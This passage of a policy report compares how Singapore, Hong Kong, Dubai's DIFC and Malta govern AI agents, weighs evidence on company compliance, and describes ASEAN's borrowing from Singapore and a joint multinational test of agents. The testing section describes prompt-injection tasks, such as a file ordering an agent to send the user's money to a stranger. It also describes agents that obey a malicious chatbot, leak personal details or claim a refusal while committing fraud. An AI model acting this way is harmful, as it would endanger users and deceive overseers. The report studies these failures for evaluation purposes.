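- The system processes personal data only for purposes that people have defined or approved, so it may not set its own.
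- The deployer or operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer, whose role resembles that of a data protection officer.

Because of the first condition, high-risk use is illegal until the regulator acts, and professional advisers disagree about whether it has. Baker McKenzie dates the certification framework to 2024, and Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* also describes it as published. But in January 2026, Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* still described the requirements as expected later that year. It also presents the conditions as alternatives, whereas the regulation joins them with "and". Baker McKenzie and Waystone are probably right that the framework has been published, since they describe a document that Mayer Brown may have missed. Even so, specialist law firms have told their clients different things about what is legal, although binding rules are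 supposed to give companies more certainty than guidance does.

The penalties are also unclear. Noqta's *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026) puts fines at $25,000 or more per violation, but it is a secondary source, and Regulation 10 contains no figure. People affected by a system's decision can complain under the data protection law.

DIFC consulted on changes until 18 July 2026, but they had still not been enacted in August. According to Hadef & Partners, a UAE law firm, the amendments would add safety, including protection from physical harm, to the principles that systems must follow. A company that doesn't need an Autonomous Systems Officer would still have to make somebody responsible for compliance. A new Regulation 11 would let the commissioner recognise outside accreditation and certification schemes, so a company with a robust certificate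 from another country might not need a separate one in Dubai.

Regulation 11 would suit DIFC's wish to connect rules made elsewhere. DIFC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024) calls the regulation a "plug and play" environment, where developers can build on almost any reasonable set of principles. The text names several sets that a company may cite to users, including those of the OECD, UNESCO and the American standards agency NIST. Singapore's are not on the list, but the commissioner can add other regulators' codes. Adding Singapore's voluntary documents could give them some standing in Dubai without a treaty.

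DIFC also wants to influence AI governance abroad. Dubai Media Office's *DIFC to become the world’s first AI Native financial centre* says DIFC plans to export AI governance software and trained staff to the Global South, "set a global benchmark for AI governance", and write ethics and governance frameworks that cover AI agents. The announcement also promises $3.5 billion in economic benefits and 25,000 jobs. DIFC has also adopted a standard set by others. In November 2026 it became the first financial centre to earn certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to Emirates 24|7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* (2026).

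Dubai's example shows that a jurisdiction with a small market can enforce binding law at home. Companies register in DIFC because they want to do business there, so they have to follow its rules. But the market is too small to make companies apply those rules elsewhere, since a global bank can restrict its agent in the Dubai office alone. Outside the district, foreign regulators may choose to borrow from Regulation 10, much as they may from Singapore's framework.

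### Malta: first to certify

Malta set up the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) in 2018, when enthusiasm for blockchain was high. The MDIA announced in its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (October 2019) that it was extending its certification of blockchain and similar technology to AI. It called this the world's first national AI certification programme. The programme predates Singapore's AI Verify pilot by more than two years.

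The scheme was voluntary. A developer could choose any auditor registered with MDIA, and the auditor examined the system under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than financial accounts. MDIA's chief executive at the time said in MaltaCEOs' *Stephen McCarthy* that a certificate meant an auditor had checked the technology against "the behaviour promised by the operator". This is a useful guarantee against false advertising, but a system could behave exactly as promised and still be unsafe in ways the operator never mentioned.

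It is unclear how many AI systems earned a certificate. MDIA announced the registration of its fifth systems auditor, but *Recognitions*, its overview of current schemes, does not include a count of certified systems. MDIA would have reason to publish a large number, so take-up may have been low, although the missing count does not prove it.

Developers may have stayed away because an audit takes time and money, and a certificate is only worth the trouble if customers ask for it. Malta has few customers of its own, and a buyer in Germany had no particular reason to recognise a Maltese certificate. Kenneth Brincat, a later chief executive, told Camilleri Clarke in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification* that certification offered "the utmost reassurance" to people working with a new product. He added that it was not mandatory, but that EU policy might change this.

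MDIA's later schemes are less demanding at the start. It now promotes a technology assurance sandbox, in which a developer spends up to four years bringing a product into line with international standards. An independent assessor reviews the product at the end of each phase. Another scheme offers several levels of assurance for technologies with different risks. MDIA argues that working on standards early is cheaper than correcting a finished product. Full certification may also have been too large a first step for young companies, though MDIA does not give that as its reason.

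The EU AI Act has changed the situation more than any of these schemes. As an EU member, Malta has to apply the act, and a voluntary Maltese certificate cannot exempt a company from it. BE Communications' *Digital decade* describes how MDIA evolved from a blockchain regulator into a body that also handles a mandatory framework for AI. The OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025) still listed the certification programme in July 2025, but MDIA's current overview has no separate entry for AI certification.

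The interview with Brincat was published under a headline describing the EU as "following suit". Malta did come first, but the EU had required safety assessments for many products for decades before 2019, so it did not need a Maltese model. Evidence that the drafters of the AI Act had used Malta's guidelines would be a more convincing sign of influence than the order of the dates. The case is a warning for Singapore, which also describes its agent framework as the first of its kind, because a small jurisdiction can act several years early and companies can still end up following a larger one's rules.

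### How the approaches compare

The table puts Singapore beside the other four. It covers what each had published by late 2026.

| Jurisdiction | What applies to agents | Issued by | Force | Tests | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Agentic Framework and Agentic Starter Kit (2026) | IMDA | Voluntary | Published method for testing agents | Safe use at home, influence abroad |
| Hong Kong | Guidance on agents and personal data (2026) | PCPD | Advice on how to follow a binding privacy law | None supplied; organisations should do their own | Adoption at home |
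| UAE (federal) | Target for government use and a service design guide (2026) | Cabinet; National Committee for Agentic AI | Government bodies must use agents | None in the official English summary | Better public services, and being first |
| DIFC | Regulation 10 (2023), on AI systems that use personal data | DIFC Authority | Binding within the district | Certification for high-risk systems | Attracting companies, setting a benchmark |
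| Malta | Nothing specific; general schemes for AI and other technology | MDIA | Voluntary, alongside the EU AI Act | Independent audits | Trust in local technology companies |

### What another small jurisdiction could copy

Singapore's documents are the easiest part of its approach to copy. Hong Kong's PCPD produced its checklist within about a month of the Chinese guidelines it drew on, and a ministry with a handful of specialists could adapt the Agentic Framework in much the same way. Singapore's testing software is also open-source. A government that only wants its own hospitals and banks to use agents sensibly could adopt the documents and software without copying the rest.

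A jurisdiction needs more than a published framework to have influence abroad, and one advantage Singapore has is an agency, IMDA, whose remit covers AI as a whole. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, can advise on an agent that leaks an address, but not on one that damages a connected system without touching personal data. The regulation in Dubai's DIFC has the same gap. IMDA can cover both cases. Another state could reorganise its regulators in the same way, but it would still have to find officials who understand how agents fail.

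Global firms also operate in Hong Kong, a major financial centre, and in DIFC, which hosts thousands of companies, including many banks and asset managers. Singapore stands out less for hosting such firms than for persuading them to comment on its agent framework and to let IMDA publish how they control their own agents. Companies cooperate partly because the rules are voluntary, since few would describe their mistakes to a regulator that might fine them. DIFC would find this cooperation harder to secure than Malta would.

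Malta found it difficult to build a testing industry by decree, because registering auditors did not create demand for audits. Singapore used the pilot and the sandbox to find clients for its testers before accrediting the testers. Any government willing to spend the money could do the same, but this may not be enough, because the testers will eventually have to find clients without the government's help.

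Diplomatic reach is Singapore's hardest advantage to reproduce. Singapore can draw on the Forum of Small States and on its role in founding DEPA. Hong Kong cannot join the forum because it is not a sovereign state. Malta, unlike Singapore, has a vote on EU legislation, and could promote a norm more effectively by getting it into one European law than by running a certification scheme. The UAE has the money and ambition to build a comparable network, but has so far put most of its effort into using agents.

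Even a state with all these advantages might gain little from repeating Singapore's approach. A global company may adopt a small jurisdiction's framework if that saves it the trouble of writing its own, but it has much less reason to do so if ten such jurisdictions each publish a different one. Latecomers would probably have more effect by adapting an existing framework and adding what it lacks, such as tests in their own languages or rules for an industry they know well.

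## Do companies follow the voluntary frameworks?

Companies have shown plenty of interest in Singapore's voluntary frameworks, but there is little public evidence that the frameworks have changed how companies use AI agents. It appears that no one has published a survey on whether companies follow the Agentic Framework, and that no independent researcher has measured the use of AI Verify. The available evidence consists of membership counts, companies' own accounts and a few test reports. The table lists this evidence from weakest to strongest.

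| Kind of evidence | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | More than 60 companies commented on the Agentic Framework | How many act on it |
| Membership or endorsement | More than 250 companies belong to the AI Verify Foundation | How many use its tools |
| Reported use | Version 1.5 has 14 case studies from organisations; Keppel's AI guidelines draw on an earlier framework | Whether the frameworks caused the practices |
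| Independently checked practice | Outside firms had tested 30 applications by May 2026 | Most of the results |
| Changed outcomes | City Developments closed a data leak after a test | Whether agents cause less harm at companies that follow the framework |

### Awareness and membership

Companies with lawyers have probably heard of the Agentic Framework. Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026) advises AI developers entering the Singapore market to align with it. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) covered version 1.5 for regulatory specialists on the day it came out.

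The companies that sent feedback have at least read the framework. IMDA thanks 62 industry contributors by name, from Google and Mastercard to small AI firms. Some are not companies, such as the Singapore Computer Society and Interpol. Others are testing firms, including AIDX Tech, Knovel, PwC and Resaro, four of the five that the AI Verify Foundation later accredited. A company may comment because it intends to follow the advice, because it sells something the advice recommends, or because it wants the advice changed.

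Membership of the AI Verify Foundation has roughly quadrupled since its launch in 2023, when TechNode Global reported more than 60 general members. But companies have reasons to join that are unrelated to testing their own AI. In the foundation's *What our general members say*, ABV describes itself as a "safety layer" that helps organisations deploy AI, so it can find customers among the other members. Another member is a trade association in the Philippines.

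Figures on the use of the tools would be more informative, but the AI Verify Foundation doesn't list the number of downloads or completed tests in its resource library. IMDA says the 2022 pilot of AI Verify "attracted the interest of" more than 50 companies, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM, but doesn't say how many finished a test. The foundation invites users to fill in a form about their experience, including what they did after using the toolkit. The answers could be valuable if the foundation published all of them, although companies that gave up on the toolkit are unlikely to respond.

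Adding these figures would overstate the number of companies involved, because some companies would be counted more than once. Eight of the 16 participants in IMDA's *List of Participants in Sandbox*, which covers an earlier programme, also contributed to version 1.5. X0PA, a recruitment software company, advised IMDA on AI Verify, joined the earlier sandbox and supplied a case study for the Agentic Framework.

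### What companies say they do

Keppel, an asset manager, offers the clearest link between a Singaporean framework and a company's own rules. *How Singapore's business leaders are positioning AI governance* (Loh, 2026) reports that Keppel's staff guidelines, the "10 Commandments for Safe AI Exploration", draw on Singapore's general Model AI Governance Framework and the EU AI Act. But the guidelines cover AI in general rather than agents specifically, and it is hard to tell which of the two sources supplied a particular rule.

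Loh, a professor at the National University of Singapore, also examined DBS, the country's largest bank. DBS has committed to principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency from its regulator, MAS. A bank has more reason to follow its regulator's principles than a retailer has to follow IMDA's advice, so DBS is weak evidence of how companies in less regulated industries behave.

Small and medium-sized companies seem to do much less. Loh read their public documents and found few formal considerations of risk or responsibility. Most wrote about how AI could make or save them money. Loh calls the study exploratory and does not say how many companies it covered. A company may also check its chatbot's replies carefully without publishing a policy. Even so, the finding suggests that the companies IMDA quotes are unusual.

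Agents are spreading quickly in Singapore. *Singapore agentic AI adoption rises to 51% in 2026* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey of 200 senior leaders there by ServiceNow, which sells agents. In it, 51 per cent reported using agentic AI, up from 22 per cent a year earlier. That is about 100 organisations in one sample, or seven times the number of case studies in version 1.5. Only 10 per cent had redesigned their processes so that AI could complete a task from end to end, so many of these agents may still have a narrow role. *Singapore firms scale AI as governance lags behind* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers a survey by the technology company Insight of 220 decision-makers in Singapore at organisations with at least 100 employees. Insight concluded that controls were lagging behind deployment.

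### What the case studies can prove

The 14 case studies are the most detailed evidence of how organisations control their agents, but they are a poor sample because IMDA asked for examples that demonstrate one of the framework's four dimensions and can serve as "practical examples of responsible deployment". A company that tried a recommended control and abandoned it would not fit that request. This is a sensible way to collect teaching material, and IMDA does not present the cases as a survey.

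The cases mostly describe successes. Cyber Sierra, which makes compliance software, says its agent cut the time a Hong Kong financial institution needed to complete security questionnaires from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Dayos reports how much it saved by replacing its ticketing system. Neither company says how often its agent makes mistakes. Both sell the technology they describe, as do several of the other companies.

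Some contributors admit to problems. Cyber Sierra found during development that its agent relied on expired documents, and GovTech found that its coding agents asked for approval too often. The account of the trial by Google and the Singapore government is the most candid, since it describes an agent disclosing irrelevant personal details and obeying a malicious chatbot. But none of the 14 cases reports an agent causing harm after launch. The summary of the test at City Developments explains how Knovel looked for data leaks, but only the longer case study mentions that Knovel found one.

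Showing that the framework caused any of these practices is even harder. No organisation in the 14 cases is reported to have introduced a control because IMDA recommended it. Workday credits its own responsible AI standards, and PwC places its controls within its own governance framework. Ant International, a payments company, has been trying out a method it calls the High-Order Program, in which staff confirm an agent's workflow in plain language before software turns it into code.

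The dates also make a large effect less likely. IMDA published the first version on 22 January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May, so a company had less than four months to read the advice, change its practices and write about the results. The trial with Google began in August 2025 and GovTech gave its staff coding agents that October, both before the first version. GovTech released another agent in April 2026, when it could have used the framework, but it attributes its later changes to what it learned in the first phase.

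In some cases, the influence probably ran from companies to IMDA. The framework recommends that agents follow set procedures, and a footnote cites the ride-hailing company Grab, which had already built agents that way. If researchers later find that Grab's agents follow set procedures, this will not be evidence that Grab followed IMDA's advice. IMDA also refers readers to PwC on giving agents the fewest permissions they need, and cites Microsoft's evaluation tools as an example of what to test.

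The cases are much better evidence that the advice is practical. A 75,000-person pharmaceutical company and a small software vendor both found ways to match an agent's freedom to the risk of its task. This makes it harder for other companies to claim that such controls are impossible, though they may still find them too expensive.

### Independent checks and changed outcomes

A test by an outside firm is stronger evidence than a company's own account. But Singapore's pilot and sandbox had covered only 30 applications by May 2026, compared with the foundation's 250 members. The tests also cover only selected risks in an application, such as data leakage, and not whether its deployer follows the Agentic Framework, so a chatbot could pass a leakage test even if the company using it never audits its human reviewers.

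The best documented case of a changed outcome is City Developments, which closed its data leak because of Knovel's test. It is less clear whether Singapore's programme caused the improvement, since City Developments might have hired a tester anyway. Either way, the improvement came from a hands-on test, not from the written framework.

Some consultants argue that good governance is also profitable. EY's *Organizations advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025) reports that companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees had gains in revenue and cost savings. The survey covered 975 senior executives in 21 countries, but only 30 were from Singapore, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Push for responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes*. It also compares companies that chose their own policies, and a profitable company can more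 easily afford an oversight committee, so the profits may have come first. Higher revenue also does not show that a company's agents are safer. EY has an interest in the result because it advises companies on AI governance and contributed to version 1.5.

### How companies treat other voluntary commitments

Studies of other voluntary commitments give a rough idea of whether companies will follow these frameworks. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight promises to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers in a trained model that a thief could use to copy it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

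The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent. Five of the companies later contributed to Singapore's version 1.5: Google (77 per cent), Microsoft (73), Amazon (67), IBM (53) and Salesforce (50). These large companies, which advise IMDA, averaged 64 per cent. That is above the overall average, but they still left about a third of the indicators without public evidence.

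Companies did best on promises that served their own interests. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that promise as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results. Some high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many received full marks because they made no such content.

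The scores may be too low, because companies had not promised to publish most of this information and have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. It is also unclear from the scores whether the promises changed anything. The companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the next group 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. The same may be true of companies that volunteer case studies to IMDA.

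Companies do not always keep even simple promises. Twenty companies agreed, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 or afterwards, to publish a framework for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Eight of them had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This promise is easier to check than most of IMDA's advice, since anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

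The companies that did publish frameworks often committed to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based partly on risk management in aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 per cent. Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, and some companies weakened their commitments when they revised them. The study assessed only the documents, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score suggests.

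The study closest in subject to Singapore's framework is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents themselves. It uses public information on 30 widely used agents, collected up to 31 December 2025. The index looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, or 240 items in all, and found nothing for 135 of them. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Business agents, the kind IMDA's readers are likely to buy, had the largest share of safety items missing, at 66 per cent.

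The index stops three weeks before IMDA published its framework, so it shows what the market looked like beforehand. The table pairs some of IMDA's advice with what the index recorded.

| IMDA's advice | Agents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with an agent | 9 of 30 documented whether they do this by default |
| Be able to stop the agent | 20 of 30 documented a way to pause or stop it |
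| Run risky tasks in a sandbox | 9 of 30 documented a sandbox or similar isolation |
| Test for safety before launch | 5 of 30 disclosed internal safety results |
| Record the agent's actions | 10 of 30 showed detailed records with visible reasoning |

A developer may have safeguards that it has not documented. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive corrections. A deployer can make up for some gaps, for example by telling its own customers that they are talking to an agent. But it cannot easily assess a vendor's agent if the vendor publishes no safety results.

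These studies suggest that companies will follow Singapore's framework partially and unevenly. The framework is weaker than the White House commitments in one respect, because no company has signed it and so none can be held to its word. But much of IMDA's advice protects the company that follows it. For example, a retailer saves money if it stops its agent from paying refunds twice. It gains less from giving customers an easy way to challenge the agent's decisions, so companies are probably least likely to follow that kind of advice without pressure from regulators or business customers.

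### Do technology companies shape the rules they endorse?

Large technology companies have been involved in Singapore's AI testing from the start. IMDA consulted Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others when it developed AI Verify. Several of them are premier members of the AI Verify Foundation. Amending the foundation's membership charter requires approval from two-thirds of the premier members' representatives, so the far more numerous general members cannot block an amendment.

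Some of these companies also endorsed the foundation publicly. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, the AI company Aicadium praised the foundation and said it was committed to developing laboratories that test other companies' AI. Such laboratories would get more business if testing became more common. An endorsement like this is weak evidence that the guidance is good, and even weaker evidence that the guidance has changed the company's conduct.

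The usual reply is that officials cannot write practical guidance alone. AAP's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* quotes Josephine Teo as saying, when the foundation opened, that the government "cannot do it alone" and needed the private sector's expertise. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports the same argument about the starter kit for language-model applications, which drew on what practitioners learned in the assurance pilot. The argument is convincing for technical details, because an official who has never run a coding agent would have trouble predicting that users tire of approving harmless commands.

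Expertise does not remove the conflict of interest. Model developers benefit when guidance puts most of the work on deployers, as the Agentic Framework does. That could be a sign of lobbying, but IMDA also has its own reason to focus on deployers, since many of them are in Singapore and most leading developers are not. Some of the advice is also inconvenient for vendors, such as the suggestion that deployers look elsewhere if a vendor discloses too little.

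Outsiders cannot tell from the framework how each contributor influenced it, because IMDA names the contributors but not what each proposed. The contributors include the government's competition and consumer agency but no trade union or consumer association. IMDA could answer much of the criticism by publishing the comments it receives and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. It could also seek comments from people who are affected by agents but don't sell or deploy them, such as job applicants screened by a recruiting agent.

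### A study that would settle the question

The best test would compare similar companies, some with help applying the framework and some without. IMDA cannot withhold a public document, but it could limit who gets help. For example, if 200 companies about to deploy agents applied for a free adviser, IMDA could use a lottery to give advisers to half of them now and the rest a year later.

Independent testers would visit every company at the start and again after nine months, without knowing which ones had an adviser. They would check whether each agent has permissions it doesn't need and whether the system blocks unapproved payments. They would also slip faulty proposals into the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This would be more reliable than the override rate alone.

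The researchers should count every company that won the lottery, even those that ignored their adviser, because otherwise they would be comparing diligent companies with average ones. With 100 companies in each group, they would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in the share of companies that enforce approvals through the system. Serious incidents would probably be too rare to compare, so the study would have to rely on simulated ones. Someone other than IMDA should run the study and commit in advance to publishing the results.

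The lottery would measure the effect of advice, not of the document alone. To study the document, researchers could collect companies' internal policies from before and after its publication, both in Singapore and in places such as Hong Kong. Version 1.5 added the suggestion to track reviewers' override rates and response times together. If Singaporean policies began to include both measures after May 2026 but the pairing remained rare elsewhere, the framework would be the most likely cause. Researchers would have to exclude the companies that sent IMDA feedback, since one of them may have proposed the idea.

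An easier check would be to repeat the agent index. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop IBM's watsonx agents or Alibaba's MobileAgent, even though both could run on their own. IBM and Alibaba's cloud business later contributed to a framework that recommends being able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. If the companies' documentation still describes no way to stop these agents, contributing to the framework will have done little for their customers on that point.

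## Have other governments and standards bodies taken up Singapore's work?

Southeast Asian governments copied parts of Singapore's AI frameworks almost word for word in two regional guides that ASEAN issued in 2024 and 2025, before Singapore published its Agentic Framework. There is much weaker evidence that governments have adopted Singapore's newer advice on agents, although several have worked with Singapore on testing agents.

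### The ASEAN guides

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed their first guide to AI governance at a meeting in Singapore on 2 February 2024, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The voluntary guide (ASEAN, 2024) covers "traditional" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Its main chapter for companies covers internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations, and communication with stakeholders. Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) covers the same four areas under the same headings and in the same order. It is the second edition of the country's first AI framework and comes from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), a role that IMDA holds by law.

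ASEAN borrowed directly from Singapore's framework. The two documents share wording as well as the same four topics, which makes it unlikely that they were written independently. Apart from a comma, both describe operations management as "Issues to be considered when developing, selecting and maintaining AI models". ASEAN even repeated a grammatical error, as both texts offer a method "to aid organisations in setting its risk appetite", where "its" should be "their". A sentence in ASEAN's introduction, about governments having "begun issuing principles, frameworks and recommendations", also appears in the foreword to Singapore's framework.

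ASEAN's own account of its sources does not show that the main chapter drew on Singapore's framework. ASEAN mentions the framework as an example of existing work, but it names UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI as its drafting references. Counting citations alone would therefore have credited the chapter to the wrong sources.

The EU and UNESCO texts may have influenced the ASEAN guide's principles more than Singapore's framework did. Singapore's framework has only two principles, while the guide has seven, including security, accountability, robustness, and "privacy and data governance", which is also a heading in the EU guidelines. ASEAN combined widely shared principles with Singapore's practical advice. This supports the view that a small state is most likely to have influence through the details that general principles leave out.

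ASEAN released its second guide, on generative AI, on 17 January 2025 at another meeting of digital ministers, as Juwita (2025) reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*. It follows the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), written by the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA. This time the drafters rewrote most of the sentences but kept the structure and many of the ideas.

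| Subject | Singapore, 2024 | ASEAN, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Nine dimensions, from accountability to AI for public good | The same nine, in the same order |
| Why responsibility can be unclear | "multiple layers in the tech stack" | "multiple layers in its technology stack" |
| What developers should disclose | Information like a "food label" | Information like "food or ingredient labels" |
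| Reporting failures | "an established practice" | "an established practice" |
| Models for outside testing | Finance and healthcare | Finance and healthcare |

ASEAN (2025) was more open about its sources. An appendix names 32 documents that the drafters consulted, five of them from Singaporean bodies, including both frameworks that ASEAN borrowed from. But the appendix lists them alphabetically among papers from the White House, China's foreign ministry, Google and many others, so a reader could not tell that one of the Singaporean documents had supplied the nine dimensions.

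Singapore's framework is for everyone involved in AI, including companies. The second ASEAN guide adapts it for policymakers and recommends things that ASEAN could do as a region. For example, Singapore called for common standards for AI testing, and the ASEAN guide suggests that member states agree on a list of preferred testing tools. The guide also presents Singapore's Project Moonshot as one of four detailed case studies.

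These guides are the clearest evidence that other governments have taken up Singapore's work. But Singapore is a member of ASEAN and helped write both, an influence it would not have in Brazil or Canada. The guides are also voluntary, so a government could endorse them without changing anything at home. The evidence would be stronger if Thailand or Vietnam used the four areas or the nine dimensions in a national rule or a ministry's guidelines.

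Neither guide helps a company deploy an agent. The 2025 guide mentions agentic AI only as a longer-term concern, in a passage about self-improving systems that might pursue harmful goals without human oversight. It does not discuss what permissions an agent should have or when a person should approve its actions.

### Singapore's plans as ASEAN chair

Singapore can try to fill this gap in 2027, when it will chair ASEAN. Jasmin Lau told parliament in November 2026 that Singapore intends to strengthen AI governance and testing in the region. According to AsiaOne, this includes adopting international standards and common testing tools for agents. The Agentic Starter Kit, which IMDA had published three weeks earlier, is the obvious candidate for a common testing tool.

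Common testing tools could save companies money. A retailer that uses the same refund agent in six ASEAN countries might otherwise have to satisfy six different sets of testers. ASEAN similarly argued in its 2025 guide that an agreed list of tools would give companies more certainty about the value of testing and make it easier to compare the companies that test.

Singapore will have to divide its attention between testing agents and its other plans. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reports that helping smaller businesses adopt AI will be a major priority. Josephine Teo also promised investment in shared language models and governance toolkits, and said Singapore would try to align the region's approaches to AI governance. She argued that most countries cannot realistically own every layer of AI, from chips to applications,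 and should focus on being able to govern it. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to use a shared test instead of building its own.

Teo also said that governments can agree on broad principles for moving data across borders, but that it is harder to make their technical systems and regulations work together. Testing agents poses the same problem. Indonesia and Singapore might easily agree that agents should be safe, but they would also have to agree on which failures matter and whether to accept each other's testers. Other ASEAN members may suspect that a list of Singaporean tools would mainly benefit Singapore's testing firms. ASEAN now has 11 members, and Singapore has only a year as chair to bring them to an agreement.

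ASEAN has become faster at adopting Singapore's work. It took four years to produce a guide based on the 2020 framework, but less than eight months to produce one based on the generative AI framework. A guide to agents by the end of 2027 is therefore plausible. The plan will have made a practical difference if, for example, a Thai bank accepts the results of an agent test done in Singapore without asking for a second test.

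### A joint test of agents

Governments outside the region have worked with Singapore to test AI agents through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI safety institutes and other public bodies that test AI. In the network's third joint exercise, participants from Singapore, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea tested how language models behave as agents.

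Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while its British counterpart led the cybersecurity tests, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026). *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, also names Japan as a leader of the exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

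Singapore's part of the exercise used 158 tasks, half of them about fraud and half about leaks. The table shows the three types.

| Type of task | Example | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request | Find a fake passport | Refuse |
| A harmless request, but with a malicious instruction in the material the agent reads | Read a file that contains an order to send the user's money to a stranger | Ignore or refuse the order |
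| A harmless request with a risk the user has not noticed | Post the tweets in a file, one of which contains a password | Leave out the password, or ask the user |

The agents could not do real damage because their tools were simulated. Singapore ran the tests with Project Moonshot. For each task, it recorded the agent's full trajectory, including its reasoning before each tool call. Two other language models judged whether the agent had behaved safely, and people from the participating countries also checked the trajectories.

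The tasks were in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes chose some languages with plenty of digital text and some with much less. This matters because a model may refuse a harmful request in English but not in Telugu. Native speakers checked the translations and recorded whether the agent answered in the right language, made sense, invented things, and did what it said it was doing. An agent that announced a refusal but carried out the fraud anyway would fail the last check.

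Seah and colleagues do not name the models. One of the two agents used a large, closed-weight model. The other used a smaller, open-weight model that officially supported only three of the nine languages. One of the two judges was a model that officially supported only English.

The institutes were more interested in how to test agents than in how these two models scored. Several of their design decisions are useful to other testers:

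- **Few ready-made tests existed for agents.** The institutes had to adapt some tasks from tests for chatbots, for example by changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me".
- **Imitation tools should behave consistently.** In some existing tests, a language model plays the part of the tool and may respond differently each time. The institutes wrote their own tools so that they could compare languages fairly.
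- **Translating a task is easier than translating a tool.** A tool is partly computer code, and programmers in different countries leave different parts of their code in English. The institutes tried to follow each country's usual practice.
- **One judge is not enough.** An earlier exercise had used a single model to judge the results. A second judge made it possible to see whether a mistake was peculiar to one model.

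Some of the measurements are hard to interpret. In the third type of task, an agent failed if it acted unsafely or could not work the tools, so a low score could mean either. The human checkers could also see the AI judges' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. If so, the rate of disagreement would make the judges look more accurate than they were. Testers could avoid this by hiding the verdicts until the checkers have decided.

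The exercise is the best evidence that other governments value Singapore's work on agents. They accepted its software for a shared project, used its instructions for checking trajectories, and let it lead the analysis. The other governments also contributed a great deal. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, France supplied a test for prompt injection, and France and South Korea ran their own variations. The other 148 tasks came from public benchmarks.

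Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* says the exercise aims to "seed a common approach" to testing models' safety in many languages. Researchers could assess its success by checking whether another institute later uses Project Moonshot or the instructions for checkers in a project that Singapore does not run. The institutes announced the exercise in July 2025, more than a year before IMDA published the Agentic Starter Kit, so the kit may also draw on the work of Singapore's partners.

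### International standards

A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could spread further than an ASEAN list, because companies everywhere use ISO standards in contracts. Singapore is a voting member of the joint AI committee run by ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical technology. The committee is responsible for ISO/IEC 42119, a series on AI testing. One part, an overview of how to test AI systems, came out in 2025 as a *technical specification*, which ISO publishes when a subject is not yet ready for a full standard. Another part deals with red teaming.

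Singapore's vote lets it comment on these texts but does not show that Singapore has changed them. Anyone can compare the ASEAN guides with Singapore's frameworks line by line because both are public. The committee's working drafts mostly circulate among its members, so outsiders have much less to compare.

Singapore also adopts standards from elsewhere. Lau plans to encourage ASEAN members to adopt international standards, and ASEAN's 2025 guide advises members to align with ISO, the OECD and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This makes sense for a trading nation, which gains from common standards whoever writes them.

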